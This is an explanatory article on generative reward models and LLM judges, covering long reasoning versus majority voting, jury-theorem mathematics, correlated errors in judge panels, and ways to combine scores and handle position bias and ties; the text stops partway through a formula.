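# Reasoning at length or taking many votes: two ways to get better judgments from generative reward models

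## What is a generative reward model, and how can it use more computation?

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation of another model's answer and then gives a score or a preference. Developers use this output as a reward signal to train language models and to pick the best of several answers, so errors in the evaluation affect both the training and the selection. Because the evaluation is text, the model can use more computation either by reasoning longer before it gives a verdict or by evaluating the same answer many times and taking the majority verdict.

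### A score without reasons

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but people can say which of two answers they prefer. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Developers copy the language model and train the copy on labelled comparisons to predict which text people would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the original model, called the policy, towards answers that the reward model scores higher. A reward model is also useful without further training, as in best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N candidate answers and the one with the highest score becomes the output.

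The older kind of reward model has a final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer response a to response b:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training minimises the loss log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))), which is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and large when the rejected one leads.

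The resulting model takes little computation to run, but it gives a score without reasons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this first among several limitations. The score can also reflect something other than correctness. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports one such model's scores for three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct explanation, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false explanation scored 4.66.

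A scalar model normally returns the same number for the same input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that sampling it repeatedly therefore gains almost nothing.

### A written evaluation, then a verdict

A generative judge takes a prompt x and responses a and b, and produces reasoning R followed by a verdict s. In a notation close to that of Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*:

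$$(R, s) \sim G(\cdot \mid x, a, b)$$

A judgment is one pair (R, s). The model writes it one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each new token depends on everything before it. The verdict s comes last, so different reasoning R can lead to a different verdict. A hybrid type, which Liu, Wang and colleagues call semi-scalar, writes a critique and then outputs a number through a separate layer.

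The "~" in the formula means that the judgment is a random draw. At each step the model assigns a raw score z to every possible next token, and sampling turns these scores into probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are two candidate tokens whose raw scores differ by one, the higher-scoring token is chosen about 73% of the time at temperature 1, about 88% at temperature 0.5, and always at temperature 0. A single early token can change the rest of an evaluation, for instance by leading the model to check the arithmetic instead of praising the layout. At temperature 0, sixteen runs would all produce the same judgment, so voting has no effect without some randomness.

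Verdicts come in two main forms. A pairwise judge gives a preference between two responses, either as a plain choice or on a scale. One version of Think-RM uses a scale from −3 to 3, where numbers further from zero mean a stronger preference. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, commonly from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging suits comparisons better, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, and preferences are awkward to use in standard RLHF algorithms, which require a score for each response. Pointwise scores avoid both problems, but they are coarse, so two responses of slightly different quality can easily both get a 7.

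Pairwise judges are also prone to position bias, meaning that their verdict can depend on which response comes first. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave three models pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, reached the same verdict in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in 24%. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree.

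### Prompted judges and trained reward models

The simplest way to get a judgment is to ask a general-purpose model for one. Zheng and colleagues named this practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model) and made the first systematic study of it. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. It did less well on mathematics. On ten questions, each with its two answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the misjudged problems when asked directly. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3. The sample is tiny, but the drop from 14 to 6 was an early sign that reasoning before a verdict can improve it.

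A trained generative reward model is a language model whose weights developers have adjusted for judging. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative Verifiers* that prompted judges typically do worse than trained ones on reasoning tasks. The distinction is loose, since a prompted judge's preferences can also serve as a reward in RLHF. Most training uses one or both of two methods.

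Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an input and a target text, and adjusts the weights to make each token of the target more probable. For a judge, the input is the prompt and the responses, and the target is a complete evaluation that ends in the right verdict. People can write these evaluations, but using a stronger model is cheaper. Developers then usually keep only the evaluations whose verdict matches a known label. This filter can let through bad evaluations, because a guess between two possible verdicts is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the evaluations that passed were poor. They got better ones by giving the model that wrote them a reference solution to compare against.

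Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no target text for the reasoning, only the label. For each training item the judge samples a group of G judgments. In the simplest scheme a judgment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

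$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose six of eight judgments are right. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right judgment gets an advantage A of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The update makes every token of the right judgments more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, while a limit on step size and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the change moderate. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) gets its baseline from an additional network about as large as the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves the memory for that network by using the group average instead.

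If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the item contributes nothing to training. Because the reward depends only on s, a judgment that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one. Bad reasoning must reach the right verdict fairly often, since there are only two verdicts to choose from.

### One question, judged three ways

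An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how extra computation can help a reward model catch a mistake. The problem is to work out how much Tim saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10 a month, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off together. One response prices the bundle at $8, adds $10 for Netflix, and concludes that Tim saves $42. It overlooks that the two services cost $10 each, so the bundle costs 80% of $20, or $16, and Tim pays $26 and saves $34. A scalar reward model gave this response a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the generative model, averaged over many sampled evaluations, gave it 0.0015.

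If a pairwise judge compares response a with a response b that answers $34, and writes one short judgment of a few hundred tokens, its choice depends partly on luck. It may recompute the price of the bundle and choose b, or it may note that both responses subtract the new subscriptions from $60 and choose a for its clearer layout.

Suppose the model writes sixteen short judgments, and eleven of them recompute the price. Then b wins the vote eleven to five, although any one judgment had almost a one in three chance of being wrong. But if the model usually misreads the question as $10 for the two services together, perhaps twelve of the sixteen judgments make that mistake, and a wins the vote.

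In one long judgment, the model might solve the problem itself, get $34, and find that response a disagrees. It can trace the disagreement to the $8, go back to the wording of the question, try the reading in which $10 covers both services, and reject it because of the word "each". The model can still correct an early mistake later in the same text. But it gives only one verdict, so if its reasoning settles on the wrong reading, there are no other votes to outweigh it.

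One long judgment can use fewer tokens than a vote over many short ones. In Hong and colleagues' tests on RM-Bench, short judgments from one model averaged about 400 tokens, so sixteen of them took about 6,300, while a model trained to reason at length used about 1,800 per judgment. However, the sixteen short judgments can run at the same time, while each token of a long judgment has to wait for the one before it. This is why sampling and voting is called parallel scaling and long reasoning is called sequential scaling.

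Voting over sampled reasoning was used to solve problems before it was used to judge answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions to each problem, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4% with no further training. The method requires answers from a fixed set so that the votes can be counted, which means it can be used for verdicts on which of two essays is better, but not for the essays themselves.

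The literature has other, conflicting names for the two approaches. Hong and colleagues call sampling "vertical" scaling and long reasoning "horizontal" scaling. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a reward model called Mix-GRM, uses the words nearly the other way round. In that paper, breadth (the number of criteria an evaluation covers) expands horizontally, and depth (the amount of reasoning behind each criterion) extends vertically. Mix-GRM's breadth differs from sampling, though, because it sits inside a single written judgment and involves no vote when the model is in use. The two papers are therefore easier to compare by what each model does than by these terms.

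### The benchmarks

Most tests of reward models consist of a prompt and two responses, one of which carries a label as the better. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model prefers that response, and a coin flip scores 50%. Six datasets recur in this research:

- RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs in four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat (trick questions and near misses), safety, and reasoning. On its successor, models score about 20 points lower on average, according to Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*.
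- RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety. It pairs right and wrong responses in every combination of three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), so that a model which rewards length or layout loses points.
- PPE, short for Preference Proxy Evaluations, comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. One part consists of human preferences. The other tests correctness, with material that *S2J* (2025) traces to existing tests such as MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA and MBPP Plus.
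- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one correct and one subtly wrong, and a judge must choose correctly with the order swapped as well.
- HelpSteer2-Preference offers about 10,000 pairs with human preferences, their strength, and written justifications. It serves mainly as training data.
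- HelpSteer3-Preference draws on similar sources but has harder and more varied items, grouped into code, general, multilingual and STEM.

A high score on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence of a high score on the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues list a scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, with 94.1% on RewardBench and 56.6% on each part of PPE. The benchmarks also use different kinds of labels. Some labels come from a unit test or a known answer, which settles which of two programs or proofs is right, while others record the preference of one person or a few people, with which others may disagree. Lambert and colleagues note that such disagreement caps accuracy at 60 to 70% on some older preference datasets, and extra computation in the judge cannot raise that limit.

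## Why does voting over many judgments help, and when does it make things worse?

As the Netflix example showed, a majority vote tends to return the verdict the judge reaches most often. Voting therefore helps on items the judge usually gets right and hurts on items it usually gets wrong, so its overall value depends on the mix of the two.

### The jury theorem

The classical argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that the voters are competent, meaning that each picks the correct option with the same probability p, and p is above one half. It also assumes that they are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these assumptions, adding voters makes the majority more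 likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so a single voter does best.

For an odd number n of votes, the probability of a correct majority is:

$$P_n(p) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Suppose each judgment is independently right with probability 0.7. Five votes produce the right verdict if three, four or all five are right, which happens with probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837. The probability is 0.784 with three votes, 0.901 with nine and 0.983 with twenty-five. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) proves that if a coin flip settles ties, four votes are exactly as accurate as three, and six as accurate as five, so the extra vote is wasted.

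### Why average accuracy is not enough

A judge that is right 70% of the time need not have a 0.7 chance on every item. Write q for the probability that one judgment of a particular item is right. Suppose q is 0.9 on 60% of the items and 0.4 on the other 40%. One judgment is still right 70% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, but extra votes now have opposite effects on the two groups:

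| Votes | Accuracy where q = 0.9 | Accuracy where q = 0.4 | Accuracy on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.722 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.247 | 0.698 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

Three votes gain 2.4 points over one, but five do slightly worse than three, and eleven do worse than one. With enough votes, the judge gets every item in the larger group right and every item in the smaller group wrong.

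On the easier items, the judge's mistakes are random errors that change from one sample to the next, so the other votes can outweigh them. On the harder items, the judge usually reaches the wrong verdict, which makes the error systematic. Voting lowers accuracy on these items, because a single judgment is right 40% of the time but the majority of many votes is almost always wrong. As the number of votes grows, overall accuracy approaches the share of items on which q is above one half. Unlimited voting therefore beats a single judgment only if that share is larger than the judge's average accuracy. Here the share is 60% and the average accuracy is 70%, so unlimited voting does worse.

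The early peak has a simple explanation. Two more votes can change the result only if the votes so far are split as closely as possible. Going from 2m − 1 votes to 2m + 1 changes the accuracy on an item by:

$$\binom{2m-1}{m}\,\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]^m\,(2q-1)$$

Adding two more votes raises accuracy when q is above one half and lowers it when q is below. The effect shrinks as m grows, and it shrinks faster when q(1 − q) is smaller. That product is 0.09 on the easier items and 0.24 on the harder ones. The gains on the easier items start larger than the losses on the harder ones but run out sooner, because votes on the easier items soon become so lopsided that two more rarely change the result. Votes on the harder items are still often close, so further judgments keep tipping some of them the wrong way.

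In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions many times and took the most common answer. One test set, AVERITEC, has 500 claims to mark as refuted, supported, disputed or lacking evidence, a task close to judging. Accuracy on it rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. The model answered one of the claims correctly 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more likely to be right. More calls made the vote more likely to be wrong on another claim, where the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time.

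For a task with two kinds of items, Chen and colleagues derive the best number of calls. If a share α of the items has q = p₁, above one half, and the rest have q = p₂, below it, the peak (where there is one) is near:

$$K^* = \frac{2\,\log\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

The worked example gives 3.65, and the nearest odd number is three. Accuracy can also dip first and then recover. This can happen when the judge is only slightly better than chance on the easier items and almost always wrong on the harder ones, because the losses on the harder items come before the gains on the easier ones.

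This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, because the judge fails the competence premise on 40% of the items. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, later theorems with other premises reach rival conclusions, including two that are true of this judge: a small group can be the best one, and even an enormous group can remain fallible.

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) extends the jury theorem to voters who are usually wrong. Li finds that in principle a judge with 30% accuracy carries as much information as one with 70%, provided that somebody knows to reverse its votes. Reversing votes is feasible for a judge that is wrong on most items, but it does not help when a generally good judge is wrong on an unknown minority of them.

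### How many votes are the votes worth?

When one model judges the same item several times, the judgments are independent because each is generated separately from the same prompt. Across a set of items, however, repeated judgments of the same item are correlated because some items are harder than others.

Suppose that in the worked example the first judgment of an unknown item turns out right. The item is then more likely to be an easy one, and a second judgment will be right with probability 0.786. After a wrong first judgment, the probability is only 0.5. The difference, 0.286, is the correlation φ between two judgments. Liu gives the general formula, in which μ is the average of q:

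$$\varphi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Here the variance of q is 0.06 and μ(1 − μ) is 0.21, so φ is again about 0.29. φ would be zero if every item were equally hard, and it would be 1 if the judge were always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, in which case voting would change nothing.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the premises of competence and independence are in fundamental tension, and this example shows one form of it. The voter is competent on average across all items but may not be on a particular one, and its votes are independent only when the item is held fixed.

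A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. The share of right votes among n independent votes has variance μ(1 − μ)/n. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)φ. The votes are then worth this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\varphi}$$

With a correlation of φ = 0.29 between votes, five votes are equivalent to about 2.3 independent votes, and sixteen are equivalent to about 3. Adding more votes can't raise this number above 1/φ, or about 3.5.

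The formula describes how much the vote share varies, but not the accuracy of the majority, which depends on whether the vote share is above one half on each item. In the worked example, the number of effective votes keeps rising towards 3.5, while accuracy peaks at three votes and then falls to 0.60. Liu calculates that with an average accuracy of 0.70 and φ of 0.286, accuracy can be anywhere from 0.700 to 0.786 with three votes, and anywhere from 0.40 to 1.00 with unlimited votes. The second range is so wide because a judge might always be right on 40% of items and close to a coin flip on the other 60%. Unlimited voting then gets that 60% all right if q on those items is just above one half and all wrong if it is just below, although the average accuracy and the correlation are practically the same in both cases.

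Even so, two judgments per item on a set with known labels can show whether a third is worthwhile. Liu proves that going from one vote to three cannot change accuracy by more than half the rate at which the two judgments disagree. Accuracy is certain to rise if pairs with exactly one right judgment are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. In the worked example, these rates are 30% and 15%, exactly at the threshold, so the gain of 2.4 points depends on details of the distribution that two judgments cannot reveal.

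These bounds were informative in tests on two yes-or-no tasks, deciding whether two questions are duplicates and whether a sentence answers a question. On the second task, Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed with itself on only about 0.6% of items, so voting could improve almost nothing. On the first task, raising the temperature of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.2 to 2.0 made single judgments less accurate but changed the effect of five votes from a 0.06-point loss to a 2.57-point gain. In one comparison on the second task, Phi-4-mini at the high temperature was 0.86 points behind Llama at the low temperature with a single call, but 1.04 points ahead with five votes. Ranking judges by single-call accuracy can therefore give the wrong order for a system that votes.

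### What repeated votes gain in practice

Most measured gains from repeating one judge are small and come within the first few votes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had six models check whether research reports and records of coding work by AI agents met specific written requirements. Voting helped on both, and more on the coding records, but three to five votes gave most of the gain. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), where a judge compares speech transcripts, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.8543 with one judgment to 0.8628 with three votes, then fell with five. The fall is small enough to be chance, but a mixture of easy and hard items would also produce it.

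Voting has no effect when a judge gives the same answer every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, asked four models each of 30 questions twelve times. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave twelve identical answers to every question. Across the four models, taking three votes changed expected accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.

Getting identical answers from a model is not evidence that they are correct, and turning off sampling to get them can reduce accuracy. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared the majority vote of three runs with a single run and with a run without sampling. Accuracy fell without sampling. The majority vote was more accurate than the average single run, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than the best of the three runs.

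### Nine judges, about two votes

If a model's systematic errors persist however many times it votes, a natural remedy is to poll different models, which may make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

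The judges worked on three datasets of 1,000 items each. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Every item had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the most common label. Each judge answered once, at temperature 0, so all the variety in the votes came from differences between models.

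On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the formula gives the nine judges 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would have at most about 2.6. All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

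The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of MNLI items, against 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. The panel did worse than its best member on SNLI (77.7% against 84.2%), AlphaNLI (88.7% against 91.2%) and 1,000 pairs from RewardBench (92.7% against 95.5%). Weak members can lower a panel's accuracy. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel made it more accurate, by up to 1.3 points.

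To estimate how much independent votes would have helped, Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but had the same error patterns as the real judges at each of three levels of difficulty. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 points more than the real panel. Established methods that weight votes by each judge's reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels on any dataset, even when they used the correct labels to set the weights. A less stable method closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

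The 22-point gap could arise without the judges imitating one another, because votes that are independent on each item can still tend to go wrong on the same items. This happens in the worked example, where the gap is almost as large. Nine independent votes with a uniform accuracy of 0.7 would be right 90.1% of the time, while nine votes from the example's judge, also independent on each item, are right 70.6% of the time. Kohli found that difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap, but measured it by how much people disagreed about the label, and most language models can still get an item wrong when it is clear to people. In about half of the 51 shared failures, the judges wrongly saw a contradiction, though only 16.5% of all items had that label. This looks like a common bias. For anyone deciding whether to add a tenth judge, the persistence of the overlap matters more than its cause.

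Ambiguous items explain only part of the result. Of the 51 shared failures, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and a "wrong" judgment there may mean little more than siding with a large minority. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the labels are more definite. Changing the prompt's wording or the temperature made almost no difference. On this task, asking the judges to reason step by step made them more alike, raising the correlation to 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

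Picking models from different companies did not help much either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. This fits earlier evidence, reviewed in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), that stronger models make more correlated errors.

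A much larger panel did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put 32 judges on the same three datasets and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. The count depends on the definition. When they compared the panel with the full spread of human labels instead of the most common one, it was worth between 2.3 and 6.5 human labels, depending on the dataset and on whether they matched its error or the diversity of its members' errors. The most accurate judges did not make the most accurate panel. Replacing one or two of the best five or seven with judges ranked fifteenth or lower raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The gain came from removing strong judges whose errors duplicated each other's, though finding the right replacements required labelled data.

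Judges' errors may overlap less on other tasks. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, two independent judges that each erred on 10% of items would overlap by about 5%, so the measured overlap is still well above what independence would produce. But it leaves a panel more room to improve on a single judge than Kohli's datasets did.

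### Why a panel of small models could still beat GPT-4

An earlier and more encouraging result comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel consisted of three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and they compared it with GPT-4. On three question-answering datasets the judges had a reference answer and decided whether a model's answer matched it. The table shows agreement with human judges by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement:

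| Dataset | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three, at less than a seventh of the price. It scored slightly higher than its own best member on two and slightly lower on the other, much as Kohli found on MNLI. The panel beat GPT-4 mostly because GPT-4 was weak at this task. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, each of the three small models beat GPT-4 on its own, and telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

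Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge. Their baseline was actually GPT-4, but the reconciliation still works because both studies are consistent with a panel that beats a typical judge and roughly ties with the best one. In Kohli's study, the panel scored 72.0% on MNLI, clearly better than the nine judges' average of 67.5%. GPT-4o alone scored 64.6%, so a study with GPT-4o as its only baseline would have reported that the panel won by more than seven points.

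A panel is therefore useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out takes labelled data from the task. It can also reduce the effect of one model's bias. On the Chatbot Arena comparisons, GPT-4 as judge ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes ranked it fourth. The panel's overall ranking was closer to the human one. Sixteen more votes from GPT-4 would probably have repeated its preference, but there is less reason to expect that preference in a model from another family.

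A second model adds more when its errors overlap less with the first model's. In Kohli's panel, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together were worth 1.25 votes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, whose errors correlated at only 0.161, were worth 1.72.

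## How are sampled judgments combined, and how is a model trained for it?

The jury theorem considers only which option each voter picks. A sampled judgment can contain more: a score for each response, a probability for each possible verdict, or a statement that the two responses are equally good. Rules that use this extra information can produce a different result from the same judgments, and training affects how much of it the judgments contain.

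### Counting verdicts or adding scores

For a pairwise judge the usual rule is a majority vote. For a pointwise judge it is simpler to add the scores up. If judgment j gives response i the score S(i,j), the total over k judgments is:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

The two rules can disagree. Suppose a judge scores responses A and B three times:

| Judgment | Score for A | Score for B | Prefers |
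|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | B |
| Total | 19 | 23 | |

A wins the majority vote two to one, and B wins the sum 23 to 19. The sum is right if the responses are programs and the third judgment is based on a bug that makes A crash, but the majority is right if the third judgment is based on a misreading of the question. When scores are added, a six-point gap counts six times as much as a one-point gap, so adding works better when the judge's large gaps are more reliable than its small ones.

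Adding scores also breaks many of the ties that a coarse scale produces. On a scale from 1 to 10, the total of eight judgments can take 73 values, from 8 to 80. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek argue that majority voting over forced choices can miss subtle differences because a vote doesn't record how much better the chosen response is.

### Changing the order of the responses

Neither rule removes position bias if the responses always appear in the same order. Suppose b is the better response, and the judge picks it 80% of the time when it comes first but only 40% of the time when it comes second. If b always comes second, a large vote will almost certainly go to a. If half the judgments show b first, b gets 60% of the votes on average and wins a large vote. But with rates of 70% and 20%, b would average 45% and still lose.

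Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before each judgment. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) draw exactly half the judgments in each order, so that neither order can dominate by chance. Both methods include disagreements between the two orders in the count, whereas the usual remedy counts a win only when the orders agree.

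Letting the judge declare a tie reduces the bias too. Dadkhahi and colleagues took 336 pairs of translations that human raters considered equal, and had each model compare every pair in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose, it picked the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times. With a tie option, it picked the first 220 times and the second 199 times, and called the other 253 comparisons ties. Qwen3-Next-80B favoured the second translation, 363 to 309, but picked the two almost equally often when it could declare ties.

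### Averaging the probabilities of the verdict

A judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first does not need to be sampled, because a single run of the model produces a probability for every possible score. Suppose a judge gives response A a 7 with probability 55% and an 8 with probability 45%, and gives response B a 7 with probability 55% and a 6 with probability 45%. The two responses tie if they are compared by their most likely score, or mode, which is 7 for both. If they are compared by their mean scores, A wins with 7.45 to B's 6.55.

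With unlimited sampling, the most common score would approach the mode of the model's score distribution, and the average score would approach its mean. Comparing the mode with the mean therefore shows how voting differs from averaging, without the noise of a small number of samples.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean of the judgment distribution with its mode, using GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as judges. The judges scored each response separately, scored both in one prompt, or just picked one. They were tested on MT-Bench and the four sections of RewardBench, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120 comparisons.

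Most of the mean's advantage over the mode seems to come from ties. When GPT-4o scored responses separately from 1 to 9 without an explanation, the modes tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. A tie earns half a point, while the mean picked the right response in 72% of these pairs. Breaking the ties therefore adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0 (from 84.0% to 88.0%). The same calculation for Llama 3.1-8B accounts for about 6.7 points of a 7.1-point gain. Even with scores from 1 to 99, the modes tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

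The same choice comes up when a judge compares two responses, A and B, in both orders. Suppose it gives A a probability of 90% in one order and 45% in the other. Turning each probability into a verdict before combining them gives A and B one verdict each, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 67.5%, so A wins.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict (chain-of-thought prompting) made the distribution much narrower. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Explanations often reduced accuracy when the mean score was used. Llama's accuracy with the mean was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one, and across the two scoring formats the mean did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. But when the judges just picked a response, explanations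 usually helped. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, rose from 33.4% to 75.4% on MT-Bench.

The distribution narrows because the verdict comes after the reasoning, which has mostly settled it by then. In the notation used earlier, the overall probability of a verdict s is an average over all the reasoning R that the judge might have written:

$$p(s \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{R} p(R \mid x,a,b)\; p(s \mid x,a,b,R)$$

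The probabilities after one explanation give only the last factor, for a single R. They can be close to 0 or 1 even if another explanation would have led to the opposite verdict. Finding out how often that happens requires sampling several explanations. Wang and colleagues used one explanation per prompt, generated without randomness, so their result is a reason to distrust the probabilities after a single explanation but provides little evidence about combining many.

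### Deciding when the votes amount to a tie

When a judge can declare ties, the most common of its three verdicts can be a poor summary of the votes, because a 5–4 split gives the same result as 9–0. The number of tie votes also depends heavily on the prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties in 12.4% to 37.6% of comparisons across three similar prompts.

Their remedy, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is to learn from a few labelled items what a given pattern of votes usually means. Suppose n judgments give c₊ votes to the first response, c₋ to the second and c₀ to a tie. The method computes two quantities from these counts:

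$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{c_+ + 1}{c_- + 1}, \qquad t = \log\frac{c_0 + 1}{n + 1}$$

The first measures how far one response leads the other, and the second rises with the share of ties. They go into a version of the Bradley-Terry model that Davidson extended to ties in 1970:

$$p(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{u}}{Z}, \quad p(\text{second}) = \frac{e^{-u}}{Z}, \quad p(\text{tie}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}$$

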